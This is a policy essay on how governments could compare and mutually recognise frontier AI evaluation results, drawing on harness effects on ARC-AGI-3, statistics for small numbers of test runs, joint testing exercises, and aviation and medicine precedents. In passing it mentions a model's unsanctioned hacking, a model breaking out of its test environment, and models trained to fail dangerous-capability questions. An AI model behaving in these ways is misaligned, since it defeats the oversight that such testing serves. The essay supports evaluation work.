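ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games in which a model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses the median number of actions by successful human players as the baseline. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

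With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The two harnesses' best scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness.

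The harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. With the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%. At the highest setting, the adapter run cost about $17,000 and the standard run about $26,000, so a tester with a budget of $20,000 could have afforded only the adapter run.

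OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared it with OpenAI's own harness, which kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With this harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's point that the harness affects scores.

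According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news outlets, including TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's lead was about 55 percentage points, not 92. This is still a large improvement, but a government using such a comparison to judge how quickly a danger was growing would have been badly misled.

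ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, clearly labeled. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers can do with the developer's own features. Governments testing for dangerous capabilities need results of the second kind at least as much as the first, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. But those results depend on features that the developer controls and outsiders cannot fully inspect.

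### What ten runs can show

Even if two testers use identical settings, a model will not succeed every time. In UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and a later version did so in 6 of 10, an apparent doubling of the success rate.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed runs reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

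[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the first version, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The midpoint is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or 0.356, and the interval extends 0.248 on either side, from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the later version gives about 31% to 83%.

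A simpler formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly with so few runs. If a model failed all ten runs, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester were certain. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%, so ten failures would not show that the model was incapable of the attack.

A second authority could conclude from the Mythos Preview results that both versions can sometimes complete the attack under UK AISI's conditions, which may be enough for it to warn companies. But it could not be very confident that the later version is better. If the two were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The authority also could not tell whether the later version's true success rate is above 50%, which would matter if its rules set a threshold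 there.

The authority might repeat the test and get a different result even if neither side made a mistake. If the first version's true success rate were 30%, ten new runs would produce two, three or four successes only 70% of the time, so one or five successes would not be unusual.

Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 15.4 hours per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy network, those 84 runs would take about 1,300 hours, though an institute could run many at once. AISI has released a tool called optstop that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Two countries that used the same settings could also each do half the runs and combine their results.

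A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for a badly chosen test. A thousand runs on one simulated network would give a very precise success rate for that network, but it might be a poor estimate of the rate on a hospital's network. If one country used a larger computing budget than another, extra runs would not remove the effect of that difference on their results.

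### The Network and its joint exercises

The guide for evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became the coordinator.

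The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement. The Network aims to develop methods that its members recognise. The announcement gives no budget for the Network, whose joint exercises have relied on staff from its members' institutes.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the Network's three published joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B to compare tests of academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability.

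The second exercise tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

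The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and institutes with native speakers marked the answers. On average, they judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

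The AI judge's verdicts differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it contained a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information. If Japan used this judge and France used human markers, a ten-point gap between their results could come entirely from the marking.

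Translation caused problems too. One prompt about intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Canadian testers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, so for them the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help break the law. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. But the more a country adapts its prompts, the harder it is to know whether its test is as difficult as other countries' tests.

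The main results came from a single run in each language. Earlier trials in English and Japanese had seemed consistent enough, but the researchers still recommend several runs in every language. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see how a slightly different hosting setup affected the results.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) again names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as before. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that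 the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

The fraud and leak tests used 158 tasks in nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. The agents were a closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight model, and two other models served as judges. In one kind of task, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do. It failed if it refused an ordinary request, so a model could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

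The tools in these tests were simulated. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to imitate the tools' replies, which could vary between runs, so the testers wrote fixed versions by hand to give every agent the same conditions. This made the test less realistic but easier to repeat. The testers also found tools harder to translate than tasks, because they had to decide which parts of the code a programmer would normally write in each language.

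Seah and colleagues treated these lessons about method as more important than the models' scores. The cyber part of the report also analyses how faults in the virtual machines and different prompts affected the tests. Reporting that a bug changed the score helps the next institute avoid the same bug.

### Who can repeat the tests

A joint exercise makes results more comparable only if someone other than the leader can repeat the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya marked answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools for the third, but there is no record of it running the models. It is unclear whether Kenya could check a British or Singaporean result, although Britain and Singapore could check a Kenyan task.

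Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need to be able to run and repeat tests, continue testing over time, and publish their findings without undue influence from developers or computing providers. Open-source software makes this demanding standard somewhat easier for a small institute to meet. In June 2026, AISI published parts of its own evaluation system, adding to Inspect, its free testing framework. An institute that uses Inspect still has to pay for computing and get access to the model.

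The United States is not among the named participants in the second or third exercise. It has had more influence on the Network's written guidance. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, said the consensus from the San Diego meeting reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft best practices for automated benchmarks (NIST, 2026). NIST also said CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

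### Agreement on paper

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of consensus, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they begin and choose settings that suit it, depending on whether they want to measure the model's best or normal performance. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should describe each evaluation individually, make their methods transparent enough for others to repeat, and present the main findings in a way non-specialists can understand. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

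These are sensible principles, but two institutes could follow all eight and still publish results that nobody can compare. A standard report template would do more to prevent this, and the members and companies at the meeting could not agree how flexible one should be. They also left four other questions open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the ability could cause real harm
- what evaluators should do first with limited time and money
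- how much they should publish about dangerous abilities
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of only the model

Members addressed three of these questions before the Network met in Seoul in July. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments. France's institute proposed starting with quick tests and committing more resources only where the result could change a decision. Canada's institute argued for publishing a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive questions and jailbreak techniques.

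The Network's first best-practice guide came out at the same time as the Seoul meeting. It recommends always scoring the models in a comparison the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. If one model works best with short instructions and another with long ones, and both are given the short version, the results will reflect the choice of prompt as much as the models.

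To avoid inflating the score when tuning prompts, the guide also recommends that evaluators set aside a few questions for early experiments, use 70 to 80% of the rest to improve the prompts and settings, and save 20 to 30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, and they can leave too few final questions when a test is small. An institute with 100 secret biology questions may have only 25 left for the final score. A model that got 15 of them right would score 60%, with a Wilson interval of about 41 to 77%.

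The guide covers automated question-and-answer tests but leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It therefore does not cover UK AISI's simulated network attacks or its study of Astra's unsanctioned hacking. This is a large gap for governments worried about dangerous models, because the most important pre-release results already come from the kinds of test the guide omits. The Network started with the easier tests, and AISI says agents are next.

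The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on automated benchmarks, and refers evaluators to it for more detail on agents. Britain and the United States have also written a joint paper on analysing test logs. These documents are guidance that no developer or institute has to follow.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a more general standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to validate their methods and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. A laboratory that reported "6 of 10" with no interval would have trouble meeting that requirement. But the standard covers laboratories that test anything from steel to drinking water, so it does not specify how many runs an AI institute should do or how to score cheating. It also does not determine whether an authority can legally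 accept another country's result.

Developers also need common methods, because they do most of the testing. On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which identifies the technical practices AISI considers most urgent for frontier developers and sets out how AISI will work with industry to develop them. If a developer and an institute record their tests in the same way, the institute can check the developer's results instead of starting again.

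### Tests that developers can train for

A developer that knows the questions in a common test can train a model to answer them, and a model can also learn them by accident if they turn up in its training data. If a model that would normally score 40% on a 200-question test had memorised the answers to 60 of the questions, it would get those 60 right and about 56 of the other 140. Its score would rise to 58% without any increase in ability. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead train the model to fail the known questions, which would make it look safer than it is.

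Governments can avoid much of this by standardising how they test and what they report, while each keeps its own questions secret and replaces them regularly. Two institutes could agree to use ten attempts per task, switch the safeguards off, report cheating separately and publish a 95% interval. A developer could know these rules without learning any of the questions. Canada's proposal for selective disclosure would work similarly.

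This addresses the problem of training for the test well, but common methods can have blind spots. If every institute had used only ARC Prize's Standard harness, they would all have missed how much better Astra performs when it keeps its reasoning. Institutes could follow ARC Prize's practice of publishing two results. Each could run part of its test under common conditions, for comparison, and the rest with whatever tools and prompts it thinks will reveal the most. If the second result were much higher, the others would know that the common method needed changing.

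Secret questions also prevent countries from seeing whether their tests are equally hard. To compare two tests, the institutes could run both on the same few open-weight models, whose files they can all download and check. If a reference model scored 50% on the British test and 35% on the Japanese one, a new model's scores of 60% and 45% would suggest a similar improvement on both. The comparison would be least reliable for the strongest models, since open-weight models lag months behind the frontier and might fail nearly all of the hardest questions on both tests.

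## How mutual recognition of test results would work

A government that receives a clear, comparable report on a foreign model can still insist on repeating the whole test. Under a mutual recognition agreement, authorities accept each other's test results or certificates instead. Governments have used these agreements for decades for products such as aircraft and medicines, but they have published none for frontier models.

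### What one authority can accept from another

An authority can accept another country's test method, the competence of its testers, a particular result, or its decision to allow a release.

Accepting a method takes the least trust. Officials can read the instructions, run the test themselves and check whether it measures what it is supposed to. To accept a testing institute's competence, they must also trust that its staff can carry out the method well and that neither the developer nor the government pressures them. Officials can inspect the institute and watch its staff at work, but only occasionally.

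To accept a result, an authority has to believe that a test it did not see was done properly and on the right model, and that the report leaves out nothing important. If it also accepts the decision to release the model, it is trusting the other government's judgement of how much risk is tolerable.

Each level includes the ones before it, so the doubts add up. The figures below are invented.

| What the authority accepts | What it has to believe | Confidence in this step | Confidence in all steps so far |
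|---|---|---|---|
| The method | The test measures the danger | 95% | 95% |
| The tester's competence | The staff are able and independent | 95% | 90% |
| The result | This report is accurate and complete | 95% | 86% |
| The release decision | The other country's limits on risk suit this one | 80% | 69% |

Repeating part of the test can raise the third figure but not the fourth, because two governments may agree on all the facts and still want different things.

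Suppose two countries accept a finding that releasing a model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals. Each expects the model to bring benefits worth $50 million a year. In the first country, such an attack would cost $10 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million a year and the release looks worthwhile. The second country has older hospital systems and would lose $100 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, twice the benefit, so it wants stronger safeguards first. Because the countries differ only in how much an attack would cost them, neither has any reason to repeat the test.

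### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The country where a company designs an aircraft certifies it first, and other countries then decide how much of that work to check. Since 1 May 2011, an agreement has governed these checks between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under the FAA's working copy of the text, *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's approvals and its findings that a design meets a standard, but neither has to adopt the other's standards. The annexes set terms for one agency to make findings on the other's behalf, so the FAA can check an American design against a European requirement.

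EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three degrees of reliance. Some approvals by one agency count automatically in the other's system. For others, the second agency issues its own approval without a technical review. The remaining projects get a work plan, and how much of the design the second agency checks depends on the risk.

The agencies came to rely on each other more over time. Under the agreement, they were to use each other's tests "to the maximum extent practicable" (Claims Journal, *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives*, 2021). In September 2017, they signed a revision that allowed more approvals without technical involvement by the second agency (AviTrader, 2017).

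Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within six months and killed 346 people. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) explains that Boeing had added flight control software to correct handling problems caused by its changes to an earlier 737. The software relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor failed. The FAA had let Boeing employees make many of the safety findings on its behalf. Under the 2011 agreement, such findings have the same validity as the agency's own, so EASA had been relying partly on Boeing.

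EASA reviewed the repaired aircraft itself instead of relying on the FAA's judgment that it was safe. City A.M.'s *Boeing 737 Max* reports that EASA's head, Patrick Ky, gave the American authorities four conditions, including a broader independent review of the design and no delegation of the decision. EASA's report on the aircraft's return says the agency asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew its own conclusions, and soon widened its review from the faulty software to the whole flight control system. EASA also ran its own flight tests. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, after the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities had done so. Ky told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led EASA to become less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved, and that his agency would now be more independent.

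Both agencies had approved the MAX before they signed the 2017 revision, so the revision did not cause the failure. EASA might have missed the fault even if it had looked harder the first time. But a partner with a good record gets fewer checks, and other countries need those checks to notice if its work gets worse. In an AI agreement, this danger would be greatest with the best institute, because the other members would be most tempted to stop checking its work.

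The agreement survived, and in June 2026 the FAA and EASA promised to streamline approvals of new aviation technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

Recognition can also become a bargaining tool. In January 2026, President Trump said Canada had wrongly refused to certify several Gulfstream jets and threatened to decertify all aircraft made in Canada. Canada's regulator certified the remaining models on 23 February (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026). The timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the decision was purely technical, though it does not prove that the regulator lowered its standards, and the FAA and EASA had already certified one of the jets. A government that hosts most of the leading AI developers could put similar pressure on a partner that questioned its tests.

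### Security products, medicines and medical devices

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Laboratories test the products, and national authorities check their work and issue certificates. Under an arrangement made in 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. The levels mainly described how closely an evaluator had examined a product, so two products at the same level could have met quite different security requirements.

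In 2014, the members narrowed the arrangement. They now recognise certificates only up to the second level, unless the laboratory tested the product against detailed requirements that members wrote jointly for that type of product. A group of European governments continued to recognise higher-level certificates from one another. Countries without a certification system can join as "consuming" members, which accept certificates but do not issue them.

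The 1998 EU-US mutual recognition agreement covered six sectors. It worked for telecommunications equipment, but the part on medical devices never came into operation. For medicines, each side was to accept the other's factory inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to judge whether European inspectorates were as good as its own, but it had not done so when the period ended.

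The two sides renegotiated, and a revised annex on medicines took effect in November 2017, 19 years after the original agreement. The FDA began by recognising the inspectorates of eight EU countries and had recognised all 28 by July 2019. This recognition covers only inspections, so the FDA and the European authorities still decide separately whether to approve a medicine.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit of its quality system. Approved private organisations carry out the audits in a three-year cycle and must report the most serious findings to the regulators within five working days. Each regulator decides how to use the report. The FDA, for instance, accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. Canada made the audit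 compulsory in 2019, and smaller manufacturers complained about the cost.

| Regime | What members accept | Main failure | What an AI agreement could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Findings, and for some products the approval | Checks weakened before the 737 MAX crashes | Each side keeps its own standards and can act at once |
| Common Criteria | Certificates based on shared requirements | Certificates at the same level could mean different things | Narrow, detailed tests; membership for countries that only use results |
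| EU-US agreement, medicines | Factory inspections | A 19-year delay | Admit testing bodies one at a time |
| Single audit programme | A shared audit report | Cost to small companies | One audit of the company, with separate decisions |

An aircraft certificate shows that a design meets a written standard. AI authorities have no settled limit on how capable a model may be at planning a cyberattack, for example, so they can't accept each other's findings that a model "complies". They can accept a measurement, such as the share of attacks a model completed under stated conditions. Recognition of results, the third level, is therefore the highest realistic aim for now, and "passed" alone should not count as a result.

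The older regimes are also slow. If the FAA and EASA disagree, they have up to 45 days to begin consultations, and a suspension takes effect 30 days after one side gives notice. A suspension could therefore take 75 days even if the consultations failed on the day they began. A developer that changed its model every month could release two more versions in that time.

The single audit programme is easier to adapt because a company's security, monitoring and testing procedures usually change more slowly than its models. A yearly audit of a developer could stay useful through many releases, although it would not show how dangerous any one model was.

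### A procedure for AI test results

Members would first need to agree on which dangers and kinds of model to cover, and what they will accept from one another. A first agreement could cover hacking and biological knowledge, tested with safeguards off, and commit members to accepting each other's test results and nothing more. The 1998 experience suggests that in a broader agreement, the hardest sectors would delay or discredit the rest.

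Next, members have to assess the testing bodies. The aviation agreement lets each agency take part in the other's internal quality inspections, and AI institutes could exchange observers in the same way. Members could also set practical exams. A panel might hide 20 faults in open-weight models and ask each institute to find them. An institute that found 17 would have a success rate of 85%, with a 95% interval of about 64 to 95%. An exam of this size could identify a very poor tester but not rank two good ones. Members would have to repeat the exams as the models and the testers' staff changed.

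The institute that runs the test then writes a common report. The report should identify the exact version of the model, state the test conditions and scoring rules, give the uncertainty of each result, and list the planned tests that the institute did not finish. Without that list, a partner could assume that the model had passed tests the institute ran out of time to finish.

Some of this information is too sensitive to send to every member. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network of institutes, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. A common report could follow this approach, with a full version for a few governments and a shorter one for everyone else. The shorter version should say which parts are missing and why, so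 readers know how much they are taking on trust.

The institute should send the report to its partners and the developer on the same day. If the report went to the home government first, that government could hold it back to protect a domestic company. For a finding that needs immediate action, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, the five working days allowed for medical devices would be too long, and a one-day limit would be more sensible.

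The partners then need a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to ask for transcripts, extra runs or an explanation of an odd result. If none of them objected in time, they would treat the result as accepted. The deadline protects the developer from open-ended questioning, but the question period is useful to partners only if they have staff who can read the report.

Every member should keep the right to retest, and should use it on some results that look ordinary. Suppose an institute falsifies five reports over several years and its partners retest a random fifth of all its reports. They have about a 67% chance of retesting at least one of the five (1 − 0.8⁵), which may deter an institute that values its reputation. The partners would have to allow for chance variation when comparing a retest with the original.

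Members need to be able to quickly stop accepting results from an institute they no longer trust. The aviation agreement lets either side take immediate safety measures and inform the other within 15 days. It also keeps findings valid if the agency made them before a suspension. An AI agreement should copy the first rule but not the second, because if partners found that an institute had hidden bad results, they would also want to recheck its recent reports, starting with those on models still in use.

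### What happens when the model changes

The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, and the software that led to its fatal crashes was part of the update. A developer can likewise change a tested model by training it further, giving it new tools, letting it work for longer or weakening a filter. Any of these changes could make an earlier test report misleading.

Testers could not keep up if every change required a full test, so the Common Criteria system separates minor changes from major ones. The manufacturer explains the likely effect of a change, and the certification body decides whether the product needs a new evaluation. For AI, the World Internet Conference report similarly suggests reviewing major version updates and retesting after a developer has fixed a fault.

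A developer that only tightened a filter on a frontier model could send a notice. If the developer trained the model further or added new tools, an institute would run a short automated test, then a full test if the score changed substantially. If the short test had 200 questions and the model had earlier scored 40%, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so 10 points would be a reasonable trigger for the full test.

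If five updates each raised the score by four points, the model would gain 20 points without any single update reaching the trigger. Testers should therefore compare each update with the last fully tested version, which in this case would require a new test at the third update.

Results also need an expiry date even if the model stays the same, because users find better prompts and tools for it. A Common Criteria certificate normally lasts five years, but six months would be long for a frontier model. An expiry date helps less with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it, so before the developer uploads it, testers should try the retraining that users are likely to do.

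### What AI law already allows

The EU's AI Act has a clause on foreign testing bodies, but it probably does not cover frontier models. *Article 39*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, applies to bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU. It recognises the competence of such a body by letting it do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products, if it meets the same or equivalent requirements.

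Article 39 of the EU AI Act is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical equipment. General-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter. The act's definition of "conformity assessment", quoted in an independent annotated edition of *Article 39*, refers only to the requirements for high-risk systems. Under this article, a foreign laboratory could therefore check a high-risk medical device built on a frontier model, but not test the model itself for hacking ability. No notified body in the EU has that job either, because developers evaluate their own general-purpose models and the Commission supervises them.

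Recital 127 of the EU AI Act says the European Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. But a recital explains a law without creating a duty, and this one concerns conformity assessment. More directly, the Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92 to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and it can consider foreign test reports when it judges whether a developer has done enough. It could start doing this without a new law, as long as it made the final judgement itself.

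Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead. As in Illinois, the clause does not cover foreign rules, and it does not mention test results.

Among agreements between governments, the one between the United Kingdom and Canada comes closest to addressing mutual recognition of test results. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, published on 13 October 2026, says the two countries will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". That wording covers practices and does not commit either country to accept the other's test results. On joint work, the two countries promised only to explore coordinated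 evaluations and staff exchanges.

The partnership offers a way to share sensitive reports. Britain and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These governments already exchange secrets, so they could share full versions of a common report sooner than most countries could. All of them except New Zealand belong to the network of AI institutes.

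### One American model in three jurisdictions

An American developer might want to launch a model in California, the United Kingdom and the EU on 1 March 2027. None of the three issues a permit for such a launch, so none makes a release decision that the others could recognise. California requires a published report, the UK relies on the developer's cooperation, and the European Commission can demand evidence and changes.

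Suppose CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office have agreed to recognise one another's test results on hacking, biology, safeguards and unsanctioned behaviour.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer gives the testers access to a fixed version of the model |
| 4 to 29 January | CAISI tests hacking and biology; UK AISI tests safeguards and behaviour |
| 1 February | All three bodies and the developer receive the common report |
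| 1 to 12 February | The partners ask questions |
| 15 to 26 February | The AI Office repeats part of the hacking test with its own secret tasks |
| 1 March | The developer publishes its report for California and launches the model |

The whole process takes eight weeks. If each body instead spent four weeks testing all four subjects, the developer would wait twelve weeks if the bodies worked one after another, or four if they worked at the same time. Recognition is slower than parallel testing in this example, but it takes far less work because the bodies run four tests and part of a fifth instead of twelve.

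The report might show that the model completed a simulated intrusion in 12 of 40 runs without safeguards (30%, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 45%). It might also show that, with safeguards on, the model's filters blocked 97% of requests for help with such an attack. All three bodies accept these figures.

The same test would lead to three different responses. In California, the developer puts a summary in its transparency report and doesn't need the state's approval. The British government asks for stronger filters and warns hospitals and banks about the model's abilities, but it can't force the developer to change anything. The Commission might decide that 97% is too low and demand better safeguards, so the developer might still have to change the model for Europe.

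American secrecy could disrupt this plan. The common report could not include results from the classified federal hacking tests without permission. The government can have a model for up to 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If the White House again asked foreign testers to wait until American officials had finished, UK AISI could not start until 3 February, and the launch would probably slip to the end of March. A 90-day review would have delayed the British tests until April.

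### Who wants recognition, and who has doubts

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) recommended that countries develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition agreements. The company would benefit from having fewer tests to support, but it also expected the law to require outside testing of widely used models.

Anthropic's plan for testing in two stages would suit mutual recognition well. Every model would get a fast automatic test, designed to miss as little as possible, and a worrying result would lead to a slower test by experts. Each country could repeat the fast test itself and accept other countries' results only for the slow one. Every member would then have some evidence of its own before it accepted anyone else's.

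*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, suggested in 2024 that a test by one national institute could gain credibility across the network. This would save money and spare developers repeated tests. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford University paper on cooperation between the EU's AI Office and UK AISI, includes a more modest option, in which the two bodies would align how they set and measure risk thresholds so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

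The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 advises countries to begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". This order makes sense because a joint test lets officials see how their partners work before they have to rely on them. Similarly, the FAA's *Annex 1 of the U.S.-EU Safety Agreement* allows the U.S. and EU aviation agencies to certify a product jointly where appropriate.

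Others doubt that the science is ready. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, co-hosted a workshop in Singapore in December 2024 with more than 20 specialists from over six countries. The workshop summary says formal testing standards "may be premature" and favours letting different approaches develop and having countries build open sets of tests together. If one country's method is much better than another's, an early agreement could make it harder to drop the worse one.

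That is a good reason to leave pass marks out of an agreement and give every recognised method an expiry date, but it is a weaker reason to wait. The workshop took place almost two years before the Network's first guide to automated tests, and governments already make decisions using imperfect results. A small trial would show which results a second institute could reproduce.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, is sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards, according to a 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The article also warns that companies could face overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. Mutual recognition is a middle course between a single global tester and dozens of separate ones, but it works only if members can tell good testing from bad.

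### Weak members and countries left out

Critics of mutual recognition can argue that it lowers everyone to the standard of the weakest member. If a result from any institute is valid everywhere, a developer has a reason to choose the least demanding one. Governments also worry that others will save money or attract companies by doing less. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects states to want assurance that others are keeping to the same standards and not undercutting them.

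The size of this problem depends a lot on who chooses the tester. Suppose five institutes miss a certain fault 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 50% of the time. If the developer chooses and picks the weakest one, the fault has a 50% chance of getting through. If the members choose one at random, the average chance is 24%. If they choose two different institutes at random, and the institutes make their mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 5%. It would be higher if both institutes tended to miss the same faults, but the members should clearly choose the tester themselves.

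Member countries can also keep their own rules. The aviation agreement lets each side set its own level of protection, and an AI agreement could let a strict country add tests to the common ones. If the EU wanted 40 runs of a hacking test and Japan wanted 10, the tester could do 40 and satisfy both. The regular exams and random retests would still be necessary, because a weak institute could do all 40 runs badly. Members must also be willing to suspend an institute that fails, even one from a powerful country. Judging by the Gulfstream dispute, that could become unpleasant.

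Mutual recognition could also exclude most countries. Few governments can afford a good AI institute, and if the agreement were open only to those that have one, the rest would have to accept decisions they had no part in. But these countries already depend on foreign tests, usually with no right to see the full results or ask questions about them.

Countries without an institute would be better off as consuming members, a status borrowed from the Common Criteria. They could receive the common reports, question the testers and propose tasks in their own languages. They would need a few people who understood the reports, but not the computers and specialists required to repeat the tests. Each country would still decide for itself what to do about a dangerous model.

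Neighbouring countries could also share an institute. *Safer together* points to the EU, which represents its members in the network of institutes, and suggests working with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The World Internet Conference report adds that countries need long-term technical support and tools they can maintain locally. Recognition agreements rarely include funding for these, so the richer members would have to provide it.

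Consuming members would have the least protection if an agreement broke down. *Safer together* warns that heavy reliance on partner institutes could be damaging if political tensions stopped them from cooperating. An institute that has left all its biology testing to others for three years can't rebuild a biology team in a week. Members with institutes should therefore keep at least a small team in every field that matters to them, and occasionally repeat a partner's test even when they expect the same result.

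## Independent evaluators whose findings several countries could use

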